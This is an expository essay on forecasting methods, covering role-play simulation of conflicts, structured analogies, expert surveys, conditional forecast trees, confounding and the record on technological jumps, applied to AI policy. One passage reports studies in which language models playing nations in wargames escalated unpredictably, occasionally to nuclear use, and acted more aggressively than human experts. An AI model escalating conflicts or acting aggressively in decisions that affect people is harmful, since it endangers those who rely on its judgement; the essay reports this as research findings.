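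The mediators first met separately to discuss how they might handle the case. They joined their groups when the parties called them. If the parties had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator, as a new employment law required in the real dispute. Most groups took 45 minutes to an hour. At the end, the players recorded which of the listed decisions matched their own.

Eighteen of the 22 groups (82%) chose the decision that management and union had actually reached. But people who only read the description predicted this conflict better than any of the other seven, and 64% of them were right. Two of the 18 successful groups, made up of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators, argued for an hour and a half without settling. Green counted the answer they gave when he asked what would have happened if they had carried on. Without those two groups, 16 of 20 (80%) were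 right.

### Why acting might work where thinking fails

Green follows Armstrong in thinking that methods predict better when they represent the conflict more realistically. A person who reads about a strike has to imagine what the union wants, how management will reply, how the union will take the reply, and so on. With just three possible moves per side in each of four exchanges, the talks could go $3^8 = 6{,}561$ ways. A role-player decides only the next move for one side, after hearing what the other side has just said, and so doesn't have to survey all these possibilities.

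Roles also change how people read the facts. Green cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which participants estimated a fair judgment in a legal dispute. All had the same papers, but half were told they represented the complainant and half the defendant, and their estimates differed according to the side they were given. This bias would distort a neutral forecast, but it helps a simulation because the real parties have the same bias, which is part of what keeps them from agreeing.

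Knowing the roles doesn't seem to be enough to predict what actors will decide. Armstrong and a colleague had found that giving judges the role descriptions made no difference to their accuracy. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) then tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they treated as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates to think through the parties' roles in nine conflicts. The experts were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. In the published version (2011), Green and Armstrong report a small improvement from role thinking and conclude that thinking hard about a conflict is not enough.

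These results make it likely that something about acting matters, but they don't isolate what. A simulated interaction also involves more people than a solo forecast and often takes longer, but neither difference seems to explain much. Collaboration didn't help in the studies where experts could work together, and game theorists who spent more time on a conflict did no better. In the Panalba case, role-players faced no opposing party, yet 76% of their forecasts were right, against 34% for unaided judgement. Taking on the duties of a board member alongside other board members was apparently enough there. A cleaner experiment would put people into groups of five at random, have half the groups act out a dispute for an hour and the other half discuss it out of character for an hour, and compare their forecasts.

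### Forecasting from analogies

Experts relying on their own judgement predicted decisions in conflicts about as badly as students did. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 novice ones and found the experts little better than chance. The professional association INFORMS, in *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, reports an accuracy of 28% for 68 high-confidence forecasts and 41% for 35 low-confidence ones. With numbers this small the gap could easily be chance, but a decision-maker would have gained nothing by favouring the more confident experts.

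Structured analogies are a way to get more out of experts. The procedure in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) has these steps:

1. The administrator gives experts a description of the conflict and the possible decisions.
2. Each expert lists past conflicts that resemble it.
3. The expert rates how similar each one is.
4. The expert matches the outcome of each past conflict to one of the possible decisions in the new one.
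5. The administrator derives a forecast from these answers.

Suppose an expert is asked whether the US government will issue a binding order or settle for a voluntary agreement when tests find a dangerous flaw in a new AI model. The expert lists the June 2026 order against Anthropic (similarity 8 out of 10, matching a binding order), OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 (6, voluntary) and a carmaker's recall of its own cars (5, voluntary). If the administrator uses only the closest analogy, the forecast is a binding order. If the administrator adds up the ratings for each outcome, the forecast is a voluntary agreement, by 11 to 8. The rule therefore has to be fixed before anyone sees the answers. Having the administrator derive the forecast also makes it harder for experts to pick analogies to suit a conclusion they already favour.

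Across eight conflicts, experts who used structured analogies forecast correctly 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who used no procedure. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. That figure is less reliable than the 46% because it comes from a subgroup. In his thesis, Green counted only 60 solo forecasts made with structured analogies across all eight conflicts, and a subgroup of a similar set would be even smaller. The experts in the subgroup may also have been better forecasters for other reasons.

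### What the critics said

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published several commentaries with Green's 2002 paper. Two of them, one by Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and colleagues and the other by Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might forecast some kinds of conflict better than others. Green chose his three new conflicts with this in mind. He looked for studies in which researchers had applied game theory to real conflicts, then identified the types they seemed to favour. These included civil unrest, responses to a new competitor, disputes over a shared resource, and repeated dealings among a few parties who know each other well.

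The game theorists averaged 39% on the new conflicts, compared with 26% on the five earlier ones. Nearly all of the improvement came from Water Dispute, and all seven of their forecasts for Telco Takeover were wrong. Green argues that all eight conflicts fit the favoured types to some degree, but the fit is loose, since almost any pay dispute counts as repeated dealings between familiar parties. He accepts that game theory might still work better than simulated interaction for other types of conflict.

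The game theorists may also have used little game theory. Green wrote to 558 people and received completed forecasts from 21. Six of those who declined thought game theory was the wrong tool for the task, and one called it "a mediocre predictor of actual behaviour". Five economics students later rated the game theorists' short accounts of their methods for signs of game theory, giving an average of 2.2 out of 10. Green concedes that there is no evidence that anyone built a formal model. The experiments therefore show that asking a game theorist is not much use for conflicts like these, but formal bargaining models, such as Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's, need a separate test.

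Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that biases in the study's design favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-play was probably larger than Green had found. Armstrong had run many of the original role-plays and later worked with Green, so he had a stake in the findings. Green replied to the commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green, 2002), where he maintained that none of their concerns threatened the conclusion that role-playing should be preferred.

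The fixed list of decisions is a more serious weakness. For six of the eight conflicts, people who could know the right answer wrote the list after the dispute had ended. When Green had five people rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, most of them thought that no option fully matched the real outcome in three of the conflicts, including Nurses Dispute. One called the supposedly correct option there "wishy-washy". Coding choices also changed some results. In Distribution Channel, one option was "either A or B". Green first counted it as correct and later as half correct, which alone lowered the game theorists' score from 31% to 23%. The methods still ranked in the same order when scored by the raters' judgements of usefulness from 0 to 10, with simulated interaction averaging 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1.

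The work most lacks independent replication. In 2005 Green could find no comparison of reasonable alternative methods for forecasting decisions in conflicts apart from his own and Armstrong's. Other researchers have since taken up structured analogies, and RePEc's list of works citing the 2007 paper includes comparisons of methods for forecasting special events and the success of megaprojects, but these are different problems from predicting what opponents will agree to. A result as large as 62% against 31% should be repeated by researchers who have no stake in it, using conflicts that someone else has selected.

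### Carrying the method over to AI

A confrontation between a government and an AI developer has much in common with these conflicts. According to Armstrong, role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict are responding to a large change, which describes June 2026 well. The role-players don't need to be distinguished, either. In some Zenith Investment groups, Green assigned "natural leaders" and quantitative experts to suitable roles, and those groups did no better than groups with random casting.

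Students who play a union negotiator already know something about wages, bosses and bargaining, but they know much less about how an export-control official thinks or what a developer's chief executive fears most when a rival is a month behind. Briefing papers can supply some of this knowledge, but it is unclear whether they supply enough. Even in Intelligence Rising, where most players knew something about AI, many felt uneasy playing Chinese leaders.

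The list of possible decisions is a bigger problem. Green's role-players had the list while they negotiated and knew they would have to match their outcome to one of the options. This probably steered some groups towards outcomes they would not have thought of themselves. A list written in early June 2026 might have consisted of no action, a public warning, a request to pause and a formal recall. If it left out export controls, no group could have scored a correct forecast. Organisers could instead let groups decide freely and have judges compare the results with the real decision afterwards. The modest agreement among Green's raters suggests that such judging is noisy, but this approach would allow for decisions that nobody had listed.

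Groups in the experiments also predicted only one decision at a time, in disputes that were close to being settled. An AI scenario that covers several years contains a chain of such decisions, and as with the steps of AI 2027, the chance of predicting them all correctly falls quickly. Five independent forecasts, each with a 62% chance of being right, have about a 9% chance of all being right. Simulated interaction is therefore better suited to predicting the next decision than a decade of decisions. When it is used for a single decision, no facilitator has to rule on whether a move succeeds, because the groups only have to predict what the parties will decide.

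Secrecy further limits the method, because groups working from a misleading description may agree on the wrong answer. Green could check his facts with the nurses' negotiator, but an outsider writing a description in the week of the Anthropic order would not have known what officials had already asked of the company in private.

Green wanted more studies of unresolved conflicts, which now arise regularly in AI policy. He estimated that an expert needs about 40 hours to describe a conflict well, and that ten role-play forecasts would bring the total to the equivalent of 50. A research group could write up the next dispute between a regulator and a developer within a week, run ten role-play groups, and publish the results in sealed form before the decision. After 20 or 30 such disputes, it would know whether role-play's advantage holds for AI.

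### Language models as players

Software could further reduce the cost of running these groups. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, a program from In-Q-Tel, the non-profit investor that works with the CIA and other American intelligence agencies. Language models or people can handle any part of a Snow Globe game, from writing the scenario to playing the actors and analysing the result. One of the two demonstration games was a tabletop exercise about the response to an AI incident. An organiser can run such a game hundreds of times with language models, but could not convene ministers that often.

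*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which language models played eight fictional nations. All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and on rare occasions they used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players for comparison, so it couldn't show whether people given the same rules would have escalated less.

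*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of human teams and language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The human teams were made up of 214 national security experts, and the models simulated teams facing the same choices. Humans and models agreed considerably on the broad response but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated the discussion within a team, the players were implausibly harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the simulated teams' actions.

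That last failure matters most for simulated interaction, which depends on people behaving differently once they take on a role. If a model gives much the same answer whether it plays a union leader or a manager, simulating a negotiation between the two adds nothing. However, the models in both studies are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how the systems of late 2026 would behave in the same game.

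Resemblance to human experts measures a model's realism, not its accuracy. The experts in the crisis game were playing a fictional scenario with no real outcome, so a perfect match would have shown only that the model plays as they do. Green's unaided experts would presumably have given sensible reasons for their forecasts, yet they were wrong two times out of three. A model's fluent explanation of why a minister backed down deserves no more trust than those experts' reasons until someone has compared the model's forecasts with real actors' decisions.

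The eight conflicts are no longer a fair test for a model. Green's papers and the answers have been online for years, so they may be in the model's training data, and the model could recognise even a disguised case. A fair test needs disputes that are still undecided when the model plays them, with the same descriptions given to human groups who play them out and to people who only read them.

Extra runs can't remove a shared error here any more than in games with people, and runs of one model share its training. If $n$ runs have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

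$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand runs are worth about ten. Several different models, or a few groups of people, would add more information than another thousand runs of the same one.

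## Expert surveys and conditional questions about policy

Role-play works best on a single dispute that is close to a decision. When researchers want numbers on dozens of questions, or on events decades away, they usually ask experts for probabilities. An expert who puts a date on human-level AI also makes assumptions, knowingly or not, about whether governments will slow it down and whether developers will release what they build. Some organisers tell respondents what to assume and others leave it to them, so two surveys can produce very different dates from people who agree about the technology.

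### From separate guesses to one probability

The workshop that estimated the chance of a US government-led AI project used a variant of the Delphi technique, a method of repeated estimates developed at RAND. Suppose a facilitator wants the probability that the United States will pass a law requiring licences for new AI models within two years. The facilitator defines what counts as a licence, and five experts each send in a probability with their reasons. The facilitator combines overlapping reasons, then sends everyone the list and the spread of answers. Names are left out so that nobody defers to the most senior member. The expert who said 70% explains that a draft bill has support in both parties. The one who said 5% replies that no such bill has ever left committee. Everyone then gives a second estimate, and the facilitator can repeat the process until the answers stop changing.

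In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the technique to choose research topics. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered four open questions about what the field should study and how. Four facilitators removed duplicates, grouped the suggestions and returned them for comment. Twelve of the 15 then rated each suggestion from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. The facilitators had ordered the groups by how much interest they thought participants had shown, which may have influenced the ratings. Shuffling the list for each participant would have avoided this.

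The facilitator still has to combine the experts' answers into one estimate. If the second estimates on the licensing law are 10%, 20%, 25%, 35% and 70%, the mean is 32% and the median is 25%. Converting the probabilities to odds and taking their geometric mean gives 29%. The median is unaffected by how extreme the 70% estimate is, which is useful if that expert misread the question but loses information if only that expert has seen the bill.

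Organisers usually score a forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better. A 25% forecast that a law will pass scores 0.56 if it passes and 0.06 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the probability is 25% can expect the best score by saying 25%, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, introduced a version that runs from 0 to 100%. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, always answering 50% earns 50% on this scale, perfect foresight earns 100%, and the rankings are the same as under the Brier score.

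### What respondents have to assume

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A treaty that halted large training runs might or might not count as such a disruption, so two respondents with the same views on policy could give different dates.

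Other instructions excluded developers' choices from the answers. For 39 narrower tasks, such as building a payment website, respondents estimated when a leading lab could do the task within a year if it wanted to. The instructions for these tasks were to "ignore the question of whether they would choose to", and those for the broader milestones were to "think feasibility, not adoption". This is reasonable if the subject is technical progress, but a labour ministry would be wrong to read 2047 as the year machines take over the work, because the question was about when they could.

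The same researchers also asked some respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Only the question about tasks included the condition on disruption. That difference probably explains little of the gap, because the occupation question also followed a series of questions about particular jobs, and wording has large effects in this survey. People asked for the year by which machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between tasks and occupations. A future survey could measure the condition's effect by including it for a random half of the people asked about occupations.

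The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a three-year panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of the public and of experts, including computer scientists and economists. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a wave in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050.

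Policy affects this forecast in two ways. The definition requires a "commercially available AI system", so a model that a government keeps secret or a developer never releases doesn't count. The median year is also conditional on the milestone arriving before 2100. A treaty that delays it from 2040 to 2060 therefore makes the median year later, but the calculation excludes cases where a treaty delays it beyond 2100. If we treat the median answers as one person's beliefs, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 is 40%, half the 80% chance of reaching it before 2100. The chance passes 50% in about 2057.

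LEAP sometimes asks panelists to predict what the panel will conclude. A panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to call progress rapid may be sure that it won't be, so the 30% isn't that panelist's probability of rapid progress. FRI misreported one such result at the launch, and corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out the error.

Metaculus questions are often unconditional. One reads, "Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?" Forecasters have to allow for any treaties, bans or failed safeguards before then. The AI Futures Project instead assumes in its forecasts that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption excludes the kind of slowdown the group describes in one of the two endings of AI 2027.

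Experts can also forecast governance itself. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal report foreign policy experts' forecasts of how AI and its governance would shape the world order in 2035. Almost all the experts thought that governments were failing to keep pace. Readers can at least see how these respondents viewed governments, whereas readers of a date forecast from the AI Futures Project have to look up what it assumes about them.

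### A gap without a disagreement

Suppose two forecasters agree that, without a slowdown, a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2028 and the start of 2038. They also agree that there is a 40% chance of an international slowdown, which would delay it by ten years. One assumes no slowdown and publishes a median of 2033. The other allows for the possibility of a slowdown, so their probability by the start of 2033 is only $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ and doesn't reach 50% until 2036. The first forecaster's probability reaches 90% at the start of 2037, and the second's in mid-2045.

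A reader who compared the medians would think the forecasters disagreed about technology. The second forecast can also move without any technical news. If a successful summit raises the chance of a slowdown to 60%, the median moves to late 2039. Publishing the date without a slowdown, the date with one and the probability of a slowdown would solve the problem, but forecasters would have to answer two more questions.

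### Conditional trees

Sarma and colleagues make the related complaint that an official can't tell from a forecast, such as a 20% chance of some event, whether a particular action would change that probability. They recommend conditional questions, which ask how the forecast differs under different policies. But there are far more possible conditions than anyone has time to forecast, so somebody has to choose among them.

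In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of choosing forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewers first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. They then asked for events by an early date, often 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, made it more concrete and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. The interviewers then asked about two later dates, assuming the earlier events had occurred. FRI's staff turned the results into 75 questions with exact rules for resolving them.

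The researchers measured how informative each question was by how far its answer would be expected to move a forecaster's belief. If $c$ is the event in the question and $U$ is extinction, the value of information is

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U \mid c),\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U \mid \neg c),\,P(U)\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two probabilities are:

$$D(q,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

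The researchers then divided this by the value of knowing for certain whether $U$ happens, which is the maximum possible. For example, suppose a forecaster gives extinction ($U$) a 1% chance and another event a 20% chance. The forecaster would put the risk of extinction at 3% if the event happened and 0.5% if it didn't. Learning whether the event happens would then remove, on average, about 7% of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. An event that would change the forecast much more can still score lower if it is very unlikely.

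Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction from AI, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. FRI used the results to choose a smaller set for a survey with about 20 minutes per question. FRI compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones ($p = 0.025$). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

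The top question, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. The best popular question scored 0.28%, and one on restricting computing power scored 0.13%. So the event these forecasters found most informative includes a failure to respond effectively. But the score doesn't show how much the deaths and the response each contribute, because the question combines them.

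The comparison is somewhat biased towards the interview questions, because FRI chose most of them with the help of quick ratings from the same eight people who later scored them. It chose the rival questions for popularity. The quick ratings also worked poorly, since FRI had dropped the eventual top question at that stage and only added it back later. With eight people, a single strong opinion can decide the ranking, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against giving the individual scores much weight. The scores measure how much forecasters expected to change their minds, and whether they really do will become clear only when the first questions resolve in 2030.

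A separate Forecasting Research Institute project looked for questions that could settle a dispute over how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Its 22 participants, some of whom put the chance at 20% and others at 0.12%, searched for events by 2030 that would most change their views. The eight superforecasters had taken part in this project, so they already knew the opposing arguments well.

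FRI then put some of its questions to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where forecasters answer the extinction question and four conditional pairs. For each pair, they estimate the risk if an indicator event happens and the risk if it doesn't. The series closes in 2100, so the scores will come too late to help anyone decide which forecasters to trust.

### Why a treaty can look harmful

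The difference between two conditional forecasts can misrepresent a policy's effect. If forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 16% given a treaty and 8% without one, the treaty can seem to double the danger even if it halves it.

Suppose the probability of a warning incident, such as an AI system attacking a power grid and causing limited damage, is 0.3. Governments are much more likely to sign a treaty after a warning, but it also means the technology is more dangerous than people had thought.

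| | Chance of a treaty | Chance of serious harm with a treaty | Chance of serious harm without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a warning (0.3) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| No warning (0.7) | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The treaty halves the chance of harm in both rows. Its overall probability is $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$, and the probability of no treaty is 0.69. The conditional forecasts are therefore

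$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{treaty}) = \frac{0.24 \times 0.2 + 0.07 \times 0.025}{0.31} \approx 0.160$$

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no treaty}) = \frac{0.06 \times 0.4 + 0.63 \times 0.05}{0.69} \approx 0.080$$

Both forecasts are correct, and a forecaster who published them would score well over many such cases. They differ because 77% of the futures with a treaty also had a warning, compared with 9% of those without a treaty. Similarly, people in hospital are more likely to die this month than people who aren't, because they are more likely to be seriously ill already.

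To find the effect of the treaty, we have to keep the chance of a warning at 0.3 whether or not governments sign:

$$P(\text{harm if governments sign regardless}) = 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.025 = 0.0775$$

$$P(\text{harm if they never sign}) = 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.155$$

The true effect is almost exactly the opposite of what the conditional pair suggests. The warning influences both the treaty and the harm, which statisticians call confounding. Confounding is probably common in AI policy because signs of danger often prompt governments to act, as in the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

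FRI's measure of information doesn't correct for this, and McCaslin and colleagues don't claim it does. They say that the links in a conditional tree need not be causal. In the example, learning whether governments sign would remove about 2% of the uncertainty about harm, enough to rank the treaty third among FRI's questions. Signing would be a useful warning sign, but an official who took the result for a policy recommendation would vote against a treaty that works.

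The same problem affects forecasts under different speeds of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP panelists estimated risks under set progress scenarios, which FRI says lets it "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. The identification is only partial because a world with rapid progress may also have weaker regulation or a tenser rivalry between states, and panelists' estimates include the effects of these too. The AI Pathways workshop, in which Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute looked for the most effective policies, likewise needed to distinguish a policy's effects from those of the conditions that accompany it.

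### Three remedies and their costs

Choosing policies by lottery removes the confounding. If chance decides whether countries sign, a warning doesn't make a treaty more likely, and the difference between the two conditional forecasts estimates the treaty's effect. Governments could use a lottery for just a small share of cases, with forecasters scored only on those. If governments would otherwise always sign the treaty in the example, settling 5% of cases by lottery would raise the average chance of harm by only about 0.2 percentage points. But scoring 100 forecasts would then take 2,000 decisions, and there are never that many treaties. Ministers would also struggle to justify to voters leaving them unprotected by chance. Lotteries are better suited to smaller, more frequent decisions, such as which data centres to inspect first.

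A less demanding approach is to ask forecasters about the policy separately for each possible state of its causes. A forecaster who gives all four harm probabilities in the table shows that they expect the treaty to halve the risk. But the work doubles with each yes-or-no cause added, so four causes need 32 conditional forecasts. Even with only four events, FRI considered forecasting the 16 combinations so laborious that it asked its eight superforecasters but not its experts.

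This approach also works only if the list includes the main causes that affect both the policy and the outcome. Officials often act on information that outsiders don't have, so a question that conditions only on public warnings can leave much of the confounding in place. The listed causes must also come before the policy. Asking for the effect of a treaty "given that few secret training runs take place" would leave out part of the treaty's effect, because preventing secret runs is one of its purposes.

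Forecasters can instead estimate the steps through which a policy is supposed to work. Suppose they think inspectors under a treaty would check 80% of large training runs, recognise the danger in 75% of the dangerous ones they check, and get 85% of those stopped or fixed. The treaty would then prevent 51% of the harm. The first year of inspections would test the 80% estimate, long before anyone knew whether a disaster had been avoided. But errors multiply, so if each figure is ten points too high, the treaty prevents only 34% of the harm. The steps may also leave something out, such as developers moving their training to a country that hasn't signed.

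Most experts would understand the question "How much would this treaty reduce the risk?", but nobody could score their answers, because the outcomes with and without the treaty can't both be observed. Careless forecasters would therefore have no reason to improve.

### The accuracy record

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters in 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025. Both groups expected much less AI progress than happened. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

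| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four mistakes probably share a cause, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have got all four results wrong. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

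Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

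Later LEAP results suggest that forecasters still underestimate AI progress. In April 2026, the longest software task that a model could complete 80% of the time, on METR's measure, took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Unless METR revises that figure, a further gain of less than 20 minutes would be enough to exceed the experts' median, with more than seven months left in the year. Experts also gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, which is less than one and a half doublings from the May result.

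A median can hide the views of the most accurate forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of a very hard set of programming problems by 2030, well above the median. FRI wants to find out who proves most accurate on such questions and see what else they believe. In the 2022 tournament, however, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasts of long-term risk. That gives little reason to expect much from this approach, since people who predict AI test scores well may have no special insight into policy questions such as treaties.

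### Capabilities compared with decisions

There is much less evidence about forecasts of what a government or company will do. None of the surprises that FRI highlights from its 2022 tournament was a government or company decision. Metaculus's poor result in its 2019 AI tournament concerned AI progress, and its question about a formal government veto covers the period to 2028. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes one on whether the United States would introduce new or expanded export controls on AI chips or on cloud access to computing power. Such a broad question is easier to resolve, but any of several measures would count, so a correct "yes" wouldn't show that forecasters had foreseen which one the government would adopt. LEAP has asked what share of new hires at 15 large technology companies will have a year's experience or less, which depends on thousands of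 small company decisions rather than one large one.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that comes closer to the comparison we would want. About half of its questions were about test scores, and the rest were about effects in the world, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, revenue and public opinion. But customers and voters determine most of those effects, and a forecaster can extrapolate a revenue trend but not a single order from the commerce department. The respondents were also mostly junior people with short timelines, recruited through one organisation's newsletter and posts on X.

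There seems to be no public set of resolved forecasts on AI laws, export controls and company decisions large enough to compare with the record of forecasts on AI capabilities. The nearest evidence is the poor record of unaided experts in forecasting the conflicts Green and Armstrong studied, none of which involved AI. That record is a reason to doubt that forecasts of decisions are any better than forecasts of test scores.

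Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI capabilities, so planners can prepare for faster progress than forecasters predict. Planners cannot correct forecasts of government intervention in the same way, because forecasters who expected too little of it before June 2026 might expect too much afterward.

A proper comparison would have the same people forecast both kinds of question over the same period, and measure both against a simple rule such as "no change". It would also need many questions. If Brier scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting a difference of 0.05 between the two kinds with 80% probability takes about 400 of each. Language models may make this practical. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used models with web search to write 1,499 varied questions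 and resolve them several months later. Finding 400 separate decisions would be harder, because forecasts on ten questions about one dispute between a government and a developer would mostly be right or wrong together.

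## The record on missed discontinuities, and methods against them

A forecasting tournament tests people only on events that somebody thought to ask about. Scenarios and games are supposed to help with the rest, especially sudden changes that break an earlier pattern. A list of the surprises they missed isn't enough to judge whether they do, because such changes may be so rare that planners do well to ignore most of them, and because an exercise could avoid missing any by warning of everything.

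### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, spent several years looking for abrupt progress in the history of technology, to help judge how likely it is in AI. AI Impacts (2019) measures a jump in years. Researchers divide the gain since the previous record by the average yearly gain up to then, and subtract the years that passed between the two records:

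$$D = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{old}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the best score on an AI test has been rising by 2 points a year, and a new model beats a two-year-old record by 30 points. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 15 years. It took two, so the jump equals 13 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. A researcher then judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it remarkable, and if so calls the jump robust.

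Because of the subtraction, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes the century's expected progress all at once scores zero, even though the jump would surprise a ministry that had got used to the standstill.

For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses doublings. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives went from about half to about twice the strength of TNT over roughly a thousand years, which is one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That is another 11 doublings, or more than 5,500 years of progress at the old pace.

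Whether a development counts as a discontinuity depends on the curve a researcher expects the trend to follow. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against steady growth, it was around 400 years ahead of its time. But the warships Grace used for comparison had been growing at an accelerating rate, and measured against a continuation of that acceleration, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. In the same way, an AI forecaster who expects a constant rate of progress may see a jump in a year that looks ordinary to one who expects acceleration.

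AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts 88 substantial jumps from 63 events. Of those jumps, 39 were large, but only ten events produced one that was both large and robust. These events include the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Of the 38 trends in the study, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. That share is high partly because the researchers deliberately looked for technologies that might have jumped, so Grace treats it as an upper bound at best. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate tally on the forum LessWrong, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that about four of the 50 would meet AI Impacts' standard, and thinks even that may be too many.

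A yearly rate of jumps is more useful to planners than the share of trends that had one. In Grace's study, trends averaged one large, robust jump every thousand years. At that rate, someone who follows 20 unrelated measures for a decade has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. The choice of trends makes the rate too high for technology in general, but most of the jumps happened after 1800, so an average that includes earlier centuries may be too low for today. AI measures also tend to move together, so following 20 of them is equivalent to following far fewer unrelated ones. The study covers only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a substantial jump.

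People can predict some jumps by tracking the right measure. AI Impacts (2015) puts the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they didn't count toward this trend until they could fly far enough to cross. A ballistic missile has to fly at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first one to do so would break the speed record by a wide margin. As Grace points out, anyone tracking rocket speeds separately could have predicted this jump.

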